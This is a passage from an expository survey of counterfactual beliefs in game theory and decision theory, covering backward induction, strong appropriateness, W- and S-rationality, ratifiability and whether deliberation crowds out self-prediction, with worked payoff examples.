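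Samet proves that every game of perfect information has a model that meets this condition. This answers a worry he reports from the literature that the assumptions behind backward induction are inconsistent. The proof does not make the condition compelling, because players must treat any deviation as an isolated lapse that is no evidence about the deviator's later choices. Bob does not treat deviations this way at state 2 of the three-move game.

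### Doing without counterfactuals

*A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2014) goes further and removes both strategies and counterfactuals. Each state specifies only the moves that players make, as in Samet's models, which Bonanno credits as the first of this kind. But unlike Samet's players, Bonanno's have no hypotheses about points that the game doesn't reach. The model includes a player's beliefs only when it is her turn, and they are about what will happen if she takes each available act. She is rational unless she believes that some other act would be better than the one she takes.

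His condition for backward induction is *forward belief of rationality*, which means that whoever moves is rational, believes that later players will be rational, believes that those players will believe the same of the players after them, and so on. In games of perfect information without relevant ties, this condition gives exactly the backward induction outcome.

In these models, a surprise is a change of belief over time. If Alice continues unexpectedly, Bob has some belief when his turn comes, and the model doesn't have to specify beforehand what he would have believed after a different surprise. But the assumption that divided Aumann and Stalnaker remains. In the three-move game, forward belief of rationality requires Alice to believe that, if she continues, Bob will believe that she will be rational at the end. This rules out the suspicion that made her stop at state 1. Bonanno puts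 the assumption in Alice's beliefs about the future, whereas Halpern puts it in the closest-state function.

The simpler models also have drawbacks. A player who is still deliberating has no belief about which act she is about to take, so she can't know that her choice will be rational. For simultaneous moves, Bonanno has to add an independence condition, because without it, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational.

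The models also make no predictions about points that the game doesn't reach. If Alice can end the game with a payoff of 2, and would get less than 2 from any other move whatever happened next, Bonanno's models predict that she ends it, but not what Bob would have done otherwise. Bonanno doubts that a theory of games should try to say more, because different theories can predict the same outcome but differ about an unreached point, and he sees no obvious way to decide between them. This position is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but less satisfying for judging whether a threat was empty, because when a threat works, the game doesn't reach the point where it would be carried out.

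Finally, the models allow some outcomes that a theory based on strategies would exclude. Suppose Alice can take an outside option that gives both players 2, or enter a second game where she chooses a or b and Bob, without seeing her choice, chooses c or d:

| | Bob chooses c | Bob chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice chooses a** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice chooses b** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one of Bonanno's states, Alice enters and then chooses b, and she is rational at each step. This would not be a sensible plan, because it gives her at most 1 and the outside option gives her 2. She enters because she expects to choose a and expects Bob to choose c, which would give her 3. After entering, she expects Bob to choose d instead, so she chooses b. Bob then chooses c, and both get 0. At the start, Alice was wrong about her own later choice. Bonanno could rule out this outcome by requiring players to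 predict their own later choices correctly, but his basic models don't require this, because at the start Alice can only choose whether to enter.

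## Whether an agent knows what it would believe after deviating

In Bonanno's example, Alice entered the second game expecting to choose a, then chose b because her expectations about Bob had changed. The beliefs of an agent that moves only once can differ in a similar way. A state specifies beliefs as well as strategies, so at the state where the agent deviates, it may also have different beliefs about its prospects. Its beliefs are *state-dependent* if the beliefs it would hold at that state differ from the counterfactual beliefs it holds now.

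### A cautious agent imagines a reckless act

Halpern and Pass describe a player who intends to use a conservative strategy and considers a reckless one. They treat a state as the player's view before the game, so "plays" means "intends to play". The player is in a conservative frame of mind when she estimates how the reckless strategy would turn out. If she intended to do something reckless, she would probably be in a reckless frame of mind and might estimate the same chances differently. For example, someone who would never bet her savings on a horse thinks the horse will probably lose, but she would probably rate its chances higher if she were about to make the bet.

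The formula for counterfactual belief allows this difference because it uses only the player's present probabilities, moving each state's probability to the state that f maps it to. The player also has a set of probabilities at each of those resulting states, but the formula doesn't use them.

In the two-firm example, firm 1 cooperates at states L and N and puts the probability of a leak at 0.02. If it sued, it would be at L′ with a leak and at N′ without one. The earlier calculation did not use firm 1's beliefs at L′ and N′. Now suppose that a firm that has decided to sue trusts its own secrecy and puts the probability of a leak at only 0.001.

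| | Firm 1 cooperates (L and N) | Firm 1 sues (L′ and N′) |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability it gives to a leak** | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| **Payoff it expects from suing** | −1 | 0.001 × (−99) + 0.999 × 1 = 0.9 |

Cooperating gives 0, so the cautious firm thinks suing is worse than cooperating, and the suing firm thinks it is better. Halpern and Pass's definition of rationality evaluates the switch to suing with firm 1's counterfactual belief, which comes from the probabilities firm 1 has while it cooperates. Suing is therefore valued at −1, and firm 1 is rational to cooperate. If the definition instead used the beliefs firm 1 would have after deviating, suing would be valued at 0.9 and cooperating would be irrational.

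### Strong appropriateness

As before, write Pᶜ for player i's counterfactual belief at ω about switching to s′. Halpern and Pass call a counterfactual structure *strongly appropriate* if, for every state ω, player i and strategy s′,

Pᶜ({ω′ : Pᵢ(ω′) = Pᶜ}) = 1.

The set in brackets contains the states where i's actual probabilities are exactly Pᶜ. If Pᶜ gives this set probability 1, then at every state she thinks her switch could lead to, she would hold the same beliefs about the switch's outcome as she does now. Halpern and Pass say that such a player knows her counterfactual beliefs.

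The firms fail the test. Firm 1's counterfactual belief assigns probability 0.02 to L′ and 0.98 to N′, but in either state, its actual probabilities for them are 0.001 and 0.999. Neither state belongs to the set, so the counterfactual belief assigns the set probability 0 instead of 1. Firm 1 would pass if it still put the probability of a leak at 0.02 after deciding to sue.

The word "know" can mislead here, because in the ordinary sense Firm 1 knows both its counterfactual belief and what it would believe if it sued. Its counterfactual belief, which puts the leak at 0.02, depends only on its actual beliefs, and it is certain of those. If it sued, it would put the leak at 0.001 at both L′ and N′, so while it cooperates it is certain that it would do so. Firm 1 foresees this later confidence but does not share it. Similarly, a woman might hand over her car keys before a party because she expects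 to feel fit to drive at the end of the evening and thinks she will be wrong.

An agent may also be unsure what it would believe. Halpern and Pass point out that there may be more than one reckless frame of mind, so a player's beliefs may differ across the states her switch could lead to. Suppose firm 1 might sue in either of two moods, which it considers equally likely. In one it would put the probability of a leak at 0.001, and in the other at 0.039. (The structure then needs separate copies of L′ and N′ for each mood, because a player is always certain of her own probabilities.) Firm 1 now doesn't know what it would believe about the leak. Its present estimate of 0.02 is the average of the two, but it would hold that estimate in neither mood, so the structure is still not strongly appropriate.

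### The unnoticed drug

Even in a strongly appropriate structure, an agent can be wrong about what it would believe after deviating. Strong appropriateness restricts the agent's beliefs only at states it thinks its deviation could lead to, and the deviation may actually lead to a different state.

In Halpern and Pass's example, a player doesn't realize that someone has given him a drug that affects his judgement. He is certain that he is sober, so he gives probability 0 to the state he is in. If he switched strategies, he would still be drugged, and his beliefs could be quite different from the counterfactual belief he holds now, which concerns only states where he is sober.

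Suppose the head of firm 1 is in this position, and the drug would make him certain of secrecy as soon as he decided to sue. He now assigns the leak a probability of 0.02. He also believes that he would still assign it 0.02 if he sued, and this holds at every state he considers possible. One can choose the beliefs at the remaining states so that the whole structure is strongly appropriate. Yet if he did decide to sue, he would assign the leak a probability of 0.

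In a strongly appropriate structure, a player can be mistaken about her later beliefs only if she gives the actual state ω probability 0. Suppose she gives ω some probability p above 0. The formula moves that probability to f(ω, i, s′), the state her switch would in fact lead to, so her counterfactual belief gives that state a probability of at least p. By strong appropriateness, she would then hold exactly Pᶜ there.

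### Samet's axioms

Samet's axioms for hypothetical knowledge already address whether an agent can examine its own hypothetical state of mind. Samet distinguishes the player's actual state of mind, in which she thinks "had H been the case, I would have known E", from the hypothetical one that the thought is about. He assumes that the hypothetical state is an ordinary state of mind, and that the player can examine it completely from her actual one.

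KE means "she knows E", LE means "she considers E possible", and KᴴE means "had H been the case, she would have known E". The axioms apply to every event E and every H that is true at some state.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Assumes she can fully inspect the hypothetical state of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | KᴴE = K(KᴴE) | If she thinks she would have known E, she knows that she thinks so. | no |
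| K2 | KᴴE = Kᴴ(KE) | She would have known E exactly if she would have known that she knew it. | yes |
| K3 | not KᴴE = Kᴴ(not KE) | If it is not the case that she would have known E, then she would have known that she did not know it. | yes |
| K4 | Kᴴ(E and F) = KᴴE and KᴴF | She would have known several things together exactly if she would have known each of them. | no |
| K5 | Kᴴ(LH) is always true | Had H been the case, she would have known that H was possible. | no |
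| K6 | if LH, then KᴴE = KE | If she already considers H possible, she would have known just what she knows now. | no |

These axioms do not require the two states of mind to agree. A cautious player who is not sure of secrecy now can believe that she would have been sure of it had she been about to sue. Samet's requirements are weaker in this respect than strong appropriateness.

In another respect he requires a lot, because each hypothesis must lead to a single state of mind, whereas Halpern and Pass allow several. He proves that the axioms hold exactly when there is a rule that takes the player's state of mind and a hypothesis H, and returns one state of mind in which she considers H possible. If she already considers H possible, the rule returns her present state of mind.

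Firm 1 would violate axiom K3 if it had two reckless moods and would be certain of secrecy in only one of them. It could not then say that it would have been certain, so K3 would require it to conclude that it would have known that it was not certain. That conclusion is false in the mood in which it is certain. K3 is thus the counterpart of Stalnaker's assumption that there is a single closest state.

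### Halpern's objection

Halpern (1999), in *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning*, showed that Samet's hypothetical knowledge can be reduced to ordinary counterfactuals combined with ordinary knowledge, although Samet had argued that it could not. The reduction uses the standard conditional A > B, the knowledge operator K, and some assumptions about how they interact. Halpern argued that these assumptions, and the axioms that follow from them, are unreasonable in general.

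Such assumptions can fail. Suppose there is a coin in a sealed box, but the agent has no idea whether there is. Let H be "she opens the box" and E be "there is a coin in it". The obvious translation of KᴴE is H > KE, which means that if she opened the box, she would know there was a coin. This is true, but she doesn't know it, so K1 fails. One could instead translate KᴴE as K(H > KE), which requires her to know what she would know. K1 then holds, but K3 fails, because she knows neither that she would know there was a coin nor that she wouldn't. With the first translation, K1 holds only if an agent already knows what it would find out by acting differently, but people often act differently in order to find something out.

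Samet has a partial answer, because his models describe the players before the game starts and leave out time. The hypothetical state of mind is then that of someone who is about to open the box but has not yet looked inside. This deals with the coin example but not the example of the two moods, since a firm that is about to sue can be in either mood before anything happens. According to *Conditional belief types*, a later paper by Alfredo Di Tillio, Halpern and Samet, Halpern also considered weaker versions of K3, under which a hypothesis can lead to more than one state of mind.

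### Should the cautious agent defer to the reckless one?

That later paper carries the question over to probabilities. Di Tillio, Halpern and Samet (2014), in *Conditional belief types*, give the agent a probability distribution for every condition in a certain family, which includes conditions about its own beliefs. They study three axioms, each stronger than the one before:

- **Introspection.** The agent is certain of its own conditional beliefs.
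- **Echo.** The agent's belief given a condition is a weighted average of the beliefs it would have in the states of mind that fit the condition.
- **Determination.** The agent's belief given a condition is the belief it would have in one particular state of mind that fits the condition.

Take "firm 1 sues" as the condition. If firm 1 sues in only one state of mind, in which it puts the leak at 0.001, then echo requires the cautious firm to put the leak at 0.001 on the supposition that it sues, rather than keep its own estimate of 0.02. If firm 1 sues in two states of mind, with estimates of 0.001 and 0.039, and the cautious firm considers them equally likely, echo requires the average, 0.02. Determination doesn't allow the average, so the firm would have to adopt one of the two estimates.

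Determination is very close to strong appropriateness. Both require the agent to be certain, on the supposition that it deviates, that it would then hold the beliefs it now has about deviating. Determination concerns conditional beliefs, while strong appropriateness concerns beliefs moved along a closest-state function. Di Tillio and colleagues also link determination to Samet's axioms. K2 corresponds to the case of determination that deals with certainty, and the counterpart of K3 follows from determination.

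Echo makes the agent defer to whatever it would think if it deviated. This is sensible if the agent would deviate only after learning something. It is a bad rule for the woman with the car keys, who will feel fit to drive but should not conclude from this that she will be fit. Di Tillio and colleagues defend echo when "given C" means "in a situation where I am certain of C", but say that it would be inappropriate in a model of how an agent updates its beliefs as it learns.

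They contrast their approach with that of Battigalli and Siniscalchi, whose players keep the same conditional beliefs whatever they suppose. A player in that model who supposes that she makes an unexpected choice asks what she, with her present outlook, would think if she found herself making it. She does not imagine being someone who had planned it. The drawback is that she can't make suppositions about her own beliefs. If the model allowed such suppositions, its assumptions would imply that she holds the supposed belief at every state.

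### How well people foresee their own frame of mind

These axioms don't describe how well real people foresee what they would think. Psychologists have collected evidence on a related tendency, the *cold/hot empathy gap*, in which calm people underestimate how much an emotional state would change their preferences and behaviour.

In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) offered students $2 to tell a funny story in front of their class five days later. When the day came, they asked the students again, this time about telling the story right away. In the first session, all the students watched an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining*. About half answered before the clip and the rest after it.

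| | Agreed to tell a story in five days | Agreed when it was time to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer before the clip** | 10 of 30 (33%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| **First answer after the clip** | 2 of 31 (6%) | 0 of 31 (0%) |

In the first group, everyone who changed their mind backed out. Van Boven and colleagues explain that these students had decided while calm and underestimated how strongly social anxiety would later affect them. The frightened students were more aware of such feelings, even though the horror film that frightened them had nothing to do with telling jokes.

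The evidence of overconfidence in the first group comes from six students, who all changed their minds in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time. As Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge, so few students in the second group agreed at the start that the number could hardly fall.

Another possible explanation is that the film only made students timid, without helping them foresee anything. Two further experiments count against this. In one, making people angry also reduced their willingness to perform, although anger usually makes people less averse to risk. In the other, people who had just done aerobic exercise, which lowers anxiety, were more willing to perform than those who had not.

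The students who backed out resemble the drugged player more than the cautious firm, because they apparently did not foresee the change. But what they wanted may have changed, rather than what they believed. A student could come to dread the performance more without thinking the joke any more likely to fall flat. Halpern and Pass keep a player's payoffs the same at every state and let only her beliefs vary, so the experiment is good evidence that people mispredict the frame of mind they will choose in, but only indirect evidence that they mispredict the probabilities they would assign.

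### Why the general theorems survive

State-dependent beliefs can determine whether firm 1 should sue, but they do not affect Halpern and Pass's two theorems about common counterfactual belief of rationality, which hold with or without the restriction to strongly appropriate structures. Letting players disagree with what they would believe after deviating therefore adds no strategies to the ones the theorems allow.

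In the proofs that exclude strategies, a player's choice is evaluated using the counterfactual beliefs she has when she chooses. The proofs do not require that she would have the same beliefs if she switched to another choice.

To show that the remaining strategies are possible, one has to construct a structure for them, which leaves a lot of freedom. A player need not think that she would be rational after deviating, so one can choose the beliefs she would then hold to match her counterfactual beliefs. With unilateral deviations, she can keep her present probabilities for the others' strategies and beliefs when she switches. With no restriction on f, she can believe that the others respond in the way that is worst for her, and be as certain of this after switching as she was before.

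## Judging a choice by beliefs that change with the deviation

In Halpern and Pass's test of rationality, a player judges every strategy by the beliefs she has when she chooses. Zambrano (2004) instead used the beliefs she would have after deviating. He found that common knowledge of rationality then no longer guarantees that players use rationalizable strategies.

### W-rationality

Zambrano argued that a player has no beliefs given a strategy that she is certain not to play. He instead used her beliefs at the closest state where she does play it, since she has ordinary beliefs there. In his two-player model, the closest-state function f picks the state that the player herself considers closest.

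Let P′ be the probabilities that player i would hold at f(ω, i, s′). As Bonanno reports the definition, i is *W-rational* at ω if, for every alternative strategy s′,

Σ P′(ω′) · uᵢ(sᵢ(ω), s₋ᵢ(ω′)) ≥ Σ P′(ω′) · uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ(ω′)).

P′ appears on both sides, so the player compares the two strategies as someone who had chosen s′ would. The comparison does not use the beliefs she actually holds at ω, and P′ can differ for each alternative. A-rationality uses her actual beliefs P on both sides, while Halpern and Pass's test uses P on the left and her counterfactual belief Pᶜ on the right.

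Zambrano's example is a game between Ann and Bob, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays T** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann plays M** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Ann plays B** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Ann plays B, which gives her 1 whatever Bob does. At the closest state where she plays M, she is sure that Bob plays L. At the closest state where she plays T, she gives L a probability of 1/4.

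| Deviation | Probability she would then give to L | Expected payoff of deviating | Payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Ann is W-rational because each deviation looks worse than B given the beliefs she would have if she made it. But she could do better by tossing a fair coin to choose between T and M, which would give her an expected payoff of 1.5 whether Bob played L or R.

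No single belief supports Ann's choice of B. If p is the probability of L, then B is at least as good as T only if 3p ≤ 1, which requires p ≤ 1/3. B is at least as good as M only if 3(1 − p) ≤ 1, which requires p ≥ 2/3. Ann's choice satisfies both conditions because she uses a different belief about Bob in each comparison.

*Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* proposes treating decision rules as voting rules in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves. In those terms, W-rationality uses a different voter for each contest. The Ann who would have played M decides between B and M, and the Ann who would have played T decides between B and T. B wins both contests, although the first voter would most like to play T and the second would most like to play M.

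Common knowledge of W-rationality does not ensure that players choose rationalizable strategies. Suppose Bob plays L because he is sure that Ann plays B, and he would still be sure of it if he played R. Suppose also that neither of them considers any other state possible. Then both are W-rational, and this is common knowledge. But B is never a best response, so it is not rationalizable. Once B is eliminated, Bob does better with R whatever Ann does, and Ann's best response to R is M. The only rationalizable outcome is therefore (M, R), which gives Ann 3 instead of 1.

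Halpern and Pass's test can also allow a strategy with B's payoffs, but only if Ann thinks that Bob's choice would change with hers. Zambrano assumes that Bob's choice would stay the same, so only Ann's beliefs about him change. Zambrano's result also depends on excluding the coin toss from Ann's strategies. If tossing the coin counted as a deviation, B would fail, because at the state where she tossed it, whatever she believed, Ann would expect 1.5 from the coin and 1 from B.

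### One belief for every deviation

Zambrano's stronger definition, *S-rationality*, removes this fault by requiring the player's strategy to be a best response to a single belief about her opponent that she would hold after any deviation. Ann's choice of B fails because it is not a best response to any belief.

However, the belief she would hold after deviating can still differ from the one she holds now. Zambrano uses the Traveler's Dilemma to show that common knowledge of S-rationality therefore does not lead to rationalizability either. Each traveller receives the lower of the two claims, plus the bonus or minus the penalty if the claims differ. A version with three possible claims and a bonus and penalty of 2 is enough to see what goes wrong. Player 1's payoffs are:

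| | Player 2 claims 2 | Player 2 claims 3 | Player 2 claims 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims 2** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Player 1 claims 3** | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Player 1 claims 4** | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Claiming 4 is never a best response. Claiming 3 is better unless she is certain that Player 2 claims 2, and in that case she should claim 2 herself. Once both players rule out 4, claiming 2 is always better than claiming 3. So 2 is the only rationalizable claim.

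Suppose both players claim 3 and each is certain of this. Suppose also that if either claimed 2 or 4 instead, that player would be certain that the other claims 4. Against a claim of 4, claiming 3 gives 5, while claiming 2 or 4 gives 4. Both players are therefore S-rational, and since neither considers any other state possible, their S-rationality is common knowledge. But by her actual beliefs, Player 1 gets 3 and would get 4 by claiming 2.

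Common knowledge of rationality restricts only what players believe about states they consider possible. The belief that justifies claiming 3 is one Player 1 would hold in a state she has ruled out, where she can expect Player 2 to act as no rational player would. As a result, S-rationality allows only one round of eliminating strategies that are never a best response. In the best-known version of the game, with claims from 2 to 100, both players could claim 99.

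Zambrano gets rationalizability back by assuming that a player who deviates to any other strategy would, at the closest state where she plays it, give her opponent's strategies the same probabilities as she does now. P′ and P then agree about the opponent, so W-rationality becomes A-rationality. In the example, Player 1 would still be certain after deviating that her opponent claims 3, so she should claim 2.

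Zambrano concludes that rationalizability may not rest on weaker assumptions about the consistency of beliefs than Nash equilibrium does, although game theorists usually consider it less demanding. But Nash equilibrium requires a player's belief to match what her opponent does, whereas Zambrano's assumption requires only that her beliefs at one state match her beliefs at another, so she can meet it and still be completely wrong about her opponent.

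A weaker condition would also be enough for S-rational players. Player 1 would only have to remain certain, after deviating, that Player 2 is S-rational and that he meets this same condition himself, at every level. She could then no longer expect him to claim 4, and claiming 3 would no longer be justified. Her probabilities could otherwise change in any way.

Neither assumption is needed if players judge deviations by their present beliefs. Halpern and Pass's theorem about unilateral deviations puts no condition on what the deviator would believe. Zambrano's conclusion is therefore only as strong as the case for using post-deviation beliefs.

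### Bonanno's dilemma

It is also unclear whether a player's beliefs could stay the same without something else changing. Bonanno raises this problem with a game, given here in different notation, in which the players get nothing unless their choices match. Player 1 gets 2 if both choose x and 3 if both choose y. She is certain that Player 2 will choose x, so she has decided on x too. Is she still certain of this at the closest state where she chooses y, and if so, is anything else about her different there?

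If she still believes that Player 2 chooses x, she is knowingly taking 0 instead of 2, so she is no longer rational. She can still be rational only if she has changed her mind about Player 2. If her beliefs are probabilistic, she must think it at least 40% likely that he chooses y. So in the closest state, she either has different beliefs about Player 2 or is no longer rational, unless the alternative is exactly as good as her actual choice.

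Choosing, in Bonanno's sense, means making up one's mind. A slip of the hand is therefore not a choice, so we cannot keep both by supposing that her hand slips.

Bonanno compares several earlier treatments of counterfactuals in games, which deal with this choice in different ways.

Hyun Song Shin's 1992 chapter, *Counterfactuals and a theory of equilibrium in games*, starts from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent's acts are part of the description of the world and have probabilities like everything else. Shin gives each player her own space of states. Each state specifies her choice, which she knows, and her probabilities for the others' choices. He defines distance so that the closest state where she chooses y has the same probabilities for the others' choices as the state she is in. According to Bonanno, Shin's main result is that a player is rational by this measure exactly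 when she is rational in the traditional sense. This is unsurprising, since Shin assumes that her beliefs about the others stay the same. That assumption also makes Player 1 irrational in the state where she chooses y.

Oliver Board's 2006 definition, *causal rationality*, is essentially the test that Halpern and Pass use. It does not depend on what the player would believe at the closest state or on whether she would be rational there. Bonanno's dilemma about how to describe that state therefore affects the verdict only if its answer changes what her opponents do.

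According to Bonanno, **Bicchieri and Green (1999)** add a relation of *nomic accessibility* to the model. One state is accessible from another if everything that happens at the first is consistent with the laws of nature that hold at the second. This separates what could happen from what a player believes might happen. The relation can exclude some deviations as impossible, but it doesn't pick out the closest state among those that remain. If the laws allow Player 1 to choose y either irrationally or with new beliefs, the relation doesn't determine which of these states is closer.

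Zambrano's definition allows a player's beliefs to change when she deviates, but this can almost never keep a W-rational player rational when she deviates. Suppose Player 1 is W-rational in choosing x. Then x is at least as good as y by the beliefs she would have at the closest state where she chooses y. If choosing y were also rational by those beliefs, y would be at least as good as x, so the two would be equally good. Apart from ties, then, a player is W-rational only if every deviation would be irrational by the beliefs that came with it. For example, when Ann deviates to M, her beliefs change so that she is certain of L, and M is irrational by those beliefs because it gives her 0 when T would give her 3.

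In the matching game, this has the awkward consequence that Player 1's choice can fail to be W-rational even at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players choose x, and Player 1 would stay rational if she deviated, so she would choose y only if she were certain that Player 2 did too. Under that belief, y gives her 3 and x gives her 0, so her actual choice of x is not W-rational. Likewise, when both choose y, her choice of y is not W-rational, because she would choose x only if she were certain that Player 2 did. Yet both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and in each she is right about what Player 2 is doing and would lose by switching.

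### Present beliefs or later ones

The obvious reply to Zambrano is that a player has to decide with the beliefs she has. At most, she can treat what she would think in another state of mind as a fact to consider. The cautious firm that expected to become overconfident if it sued had no reason to adopt that confidence in advance.

Bonanno has an example that supports this reply. Its payoffs are those of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other:

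| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 drives straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players drive straight, and Player 1 is certain of this. At the closest state where she swerves, Player 2 swerves too, and she is certain of that. The three tests give her these expected payoffs:

| Test | Driving straight | Swerving | Is driving straight rational? |
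|---|---|---|---|
| A-rationality | 0 | 1 | no |
| Causal rationality | 0 | 2 | no |
| W-rationality | 4 | 2 | yes |

Player 1 is certain that she is about to get 0 and that she would get more by swerving. She is W-rational only because, if she had swerved, she would have believed that the road was clear. But she actually believes that the road is not clear, so it is hard to see why the belief she would have had should reassure her.

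But A-rationality has trouble with this example too. If Player 1 takes the advice to swerve, she reaches the state where she is certain that Player 2 swerves, and by her new beliefs she should have driven straight. Whichever she chooses, she will then prefer the other. *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) discusses decisions with this structure. The matching game is self-reinforcing when Player 1 would stay rational, since each choice comes with beliefs that favour it.

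A choice avoids such regret if it is what Jeffrey called *ratifiable*, meaning that the agent would still prefer it once she believed she had finally decided on it. Jeffrey introduced the idea in the second edition of his book, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for a single person's decisions. Players in these models have already made up their minds, so their actual beliefs are those of someone who has decided. A-rationality is therefore much the same as ratifiability. In the Chicken example neither option is ratifiable, but both are W-rational. W-rationality depends on whether she would have regretted the option she rejected, which is a poor substitute for whether she regrets the one she took.

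Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, derived the formal structure of ratifiability more directly from a theory of counterfactual beliefs. This implies that Bayesian and causal decision theory coincide under certain restrictions on beliefs. The two theories can recommend different acts when an agent's act is evidence about something it does not cause, and the case for judging a choice by beliefs that change with the deviation is strongest there.

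Suppose Player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with identical twins is still undecided. She thinks her twin is 50% likely to cooperate, but 95% likely given that she cooperates and 5% likely given that she defects. She also thinks that her act has no effect on her twin's. By her present beliefs, her expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1 from cooperating and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 from defecting. If she instead judges each act by the beliefs she would have after doing it, her expected payoff is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 from cooperating and 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 from defecting.

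She now gives "if I defected, he would cooperate" a probability of 0.5. Once she has defected and updated on that, she gives the conditional only 0.05, because what would happen if she defected is then what does happen. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* proves the general result that an agent's probabilities for counterfactuals about her own acts collapse into ordinary conditional probabilities once she updates on the act. Judging each act by the beliefs that would follow it therefore leads to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news.

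W-rationality differs in that it uses the same later belief to judge both acts. For any fixed belief about the twin, defecting is better by 1, so cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is never W-rational. Zambrano's definition therefore doesn't support the argument for cooperating with a twin.

The twins also show that the reply in favour of present beliefs is not neutral. An evidential decision theorist can accept that a player should use her present beliefs, since these already include the 95% and the 5%. Evidential and causal theorists disagree about which of the player's present beliefs bear on the decision. The firm's case is different because its later confidence would come from its mood and not from anything it had learned, so even an evidential theorist can refuse to defer to it. A rule that uses whatever the agent would believe after deviating treats changes that come from learning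 and changes that come from mood alike.

"Present beliefs" can also mean either a player's beliefs before she decides or her beliefs afterwards, and these may differ. In the Chicken example, suppose Player 1 is undecided and thinks it 2/3 likely that Player 2 will drive straight. Both options then have an expected payoff of 4/3, so neither is a mistake given her beliefs before deciding, even though she would regret either one as soon as she settled on it.

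In *Rational play in games*, Bonanno calls beliefs of this earlier kind pre-choice beliefs. A player can have the same pre-choice beliefs at a state where she chooses x and at a state where she chooses y. If x is better by those beliefs, she is rational at the first state and irrational at the second. Because these beliefs leave open which of the two she will choose, there is a simple answer to the dilemma. When we suppose that she deviates from x to y, we can keep her beliefs the same and drop the assumption that she is rational.

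## Predicting one's own choice while still deciding

In Bonanno's account, a player's pre-choice beliefs leave open which option she will take, but she might still think one option more likely than another. Someone deciding between red and white wine may be 70% confident that she will choose the red. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that such predictions of one's own choice have no place in deliberation, a view Levi summarized in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

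### The thesis and the argument from bets

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two claims about an agent who is choosing among some options:

- **Weak thesis.** She does not give any of the options a probability of 0 or 1.
- **Strong thesis.** She does not give them any probabilities at all.

Spohn and Levi defend the strong thesis, but only for the choice the agent is making now. Bonanno quotes Itzhak Gilboa, who grants that people can be quite sure they won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow. Gilboa suggests treating tomorrow's decision as one that a different "agent" of the same person will make.

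The main arguments rely on the old method of measuring belief by betting rates. If a person considers 70 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, their betting rate is 0.7, and so is their probability of rain. Spohn pointed out that this method fails when people bet on their own acts. In Rabinowicz's example, an agent prefers B to A by 4 units. If she is offered a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, the net gain of 5 makes A the better choice, so she takes the bet and does A. She declines a bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6, because the net gain is only 2. Both bets cost two thirds of what they pay, so her willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the rate, and she has no betting rate for A.

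Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from a version of the weak thesis. While an agent deliberates, she must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. Suppose option a is worth 5 to her, option b is worth 3, and she can buy a bet at price P that pays 1 if she chooses a.

| | Buys the bet | Declines it |
|---|---|---|
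| **Chooses a** | 6 − P | 5 |
| **Chooses b** | 3 − P | 3 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose she has probabilities for a and b, and that they equal her betting rates.
2. At any price below 1, her best plan is to buy the bet and choose a. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1, so she is certain that she will choose a.
3. This means that b is not a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is not one of her options.
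4. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent's only options are the ones that the principles of rational choice permit. Those principles never rule anything out.
5. They ought to rule something out at least sometimes. She should therefore not have probabilities for her options.

Levi thinks an agent can reject the conclusion without contradicting herself. She could coherently regard herself as having only one option, but the principles of rational choice would then be of no use to her.

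### Replies to the betting argument

Rabinowicz objects to step 2. The agent is willing to buy the bet *and* choose a, but this doesn't show what she would pay for the bet alone. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but would not accelerate if he had any doubt that he would change lanes. Levi answers that the agent controls both whether she buys the bet and whether she chooses a, so she has no room for such doubts. If she can't control whether she does a, she may well assign it a probability, but then she is not deliberating about it.

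Levi seems right about the case he describes. But the exchange suggests that a bet on one's own act measures control over the act rather than belief about it, which is a reason not to equate probabilities with betting rates in such cases. The problem also arises outside deliberation. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, conclude that a degree of belief is not a betting rate when the bet might affect the event being bet on.

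Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would not interfere. The agent agrees to a price for a bet on her act without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell the bet, so she gains no motive for or against the act. If she gives the act a probability of 0.7 and the bet pays 10, then at a price of 7 she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. At any other price, she expects to lose in one of the two roles. If she wants to guard against the worse role, she will agree only to 7, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that an agent would rarely be so completely uncertain about which role she will get.

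Hájek has further objections to Levi's argument:

- A rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally.
- Even if she is certain of this, she may still be working out which option is the rational one.
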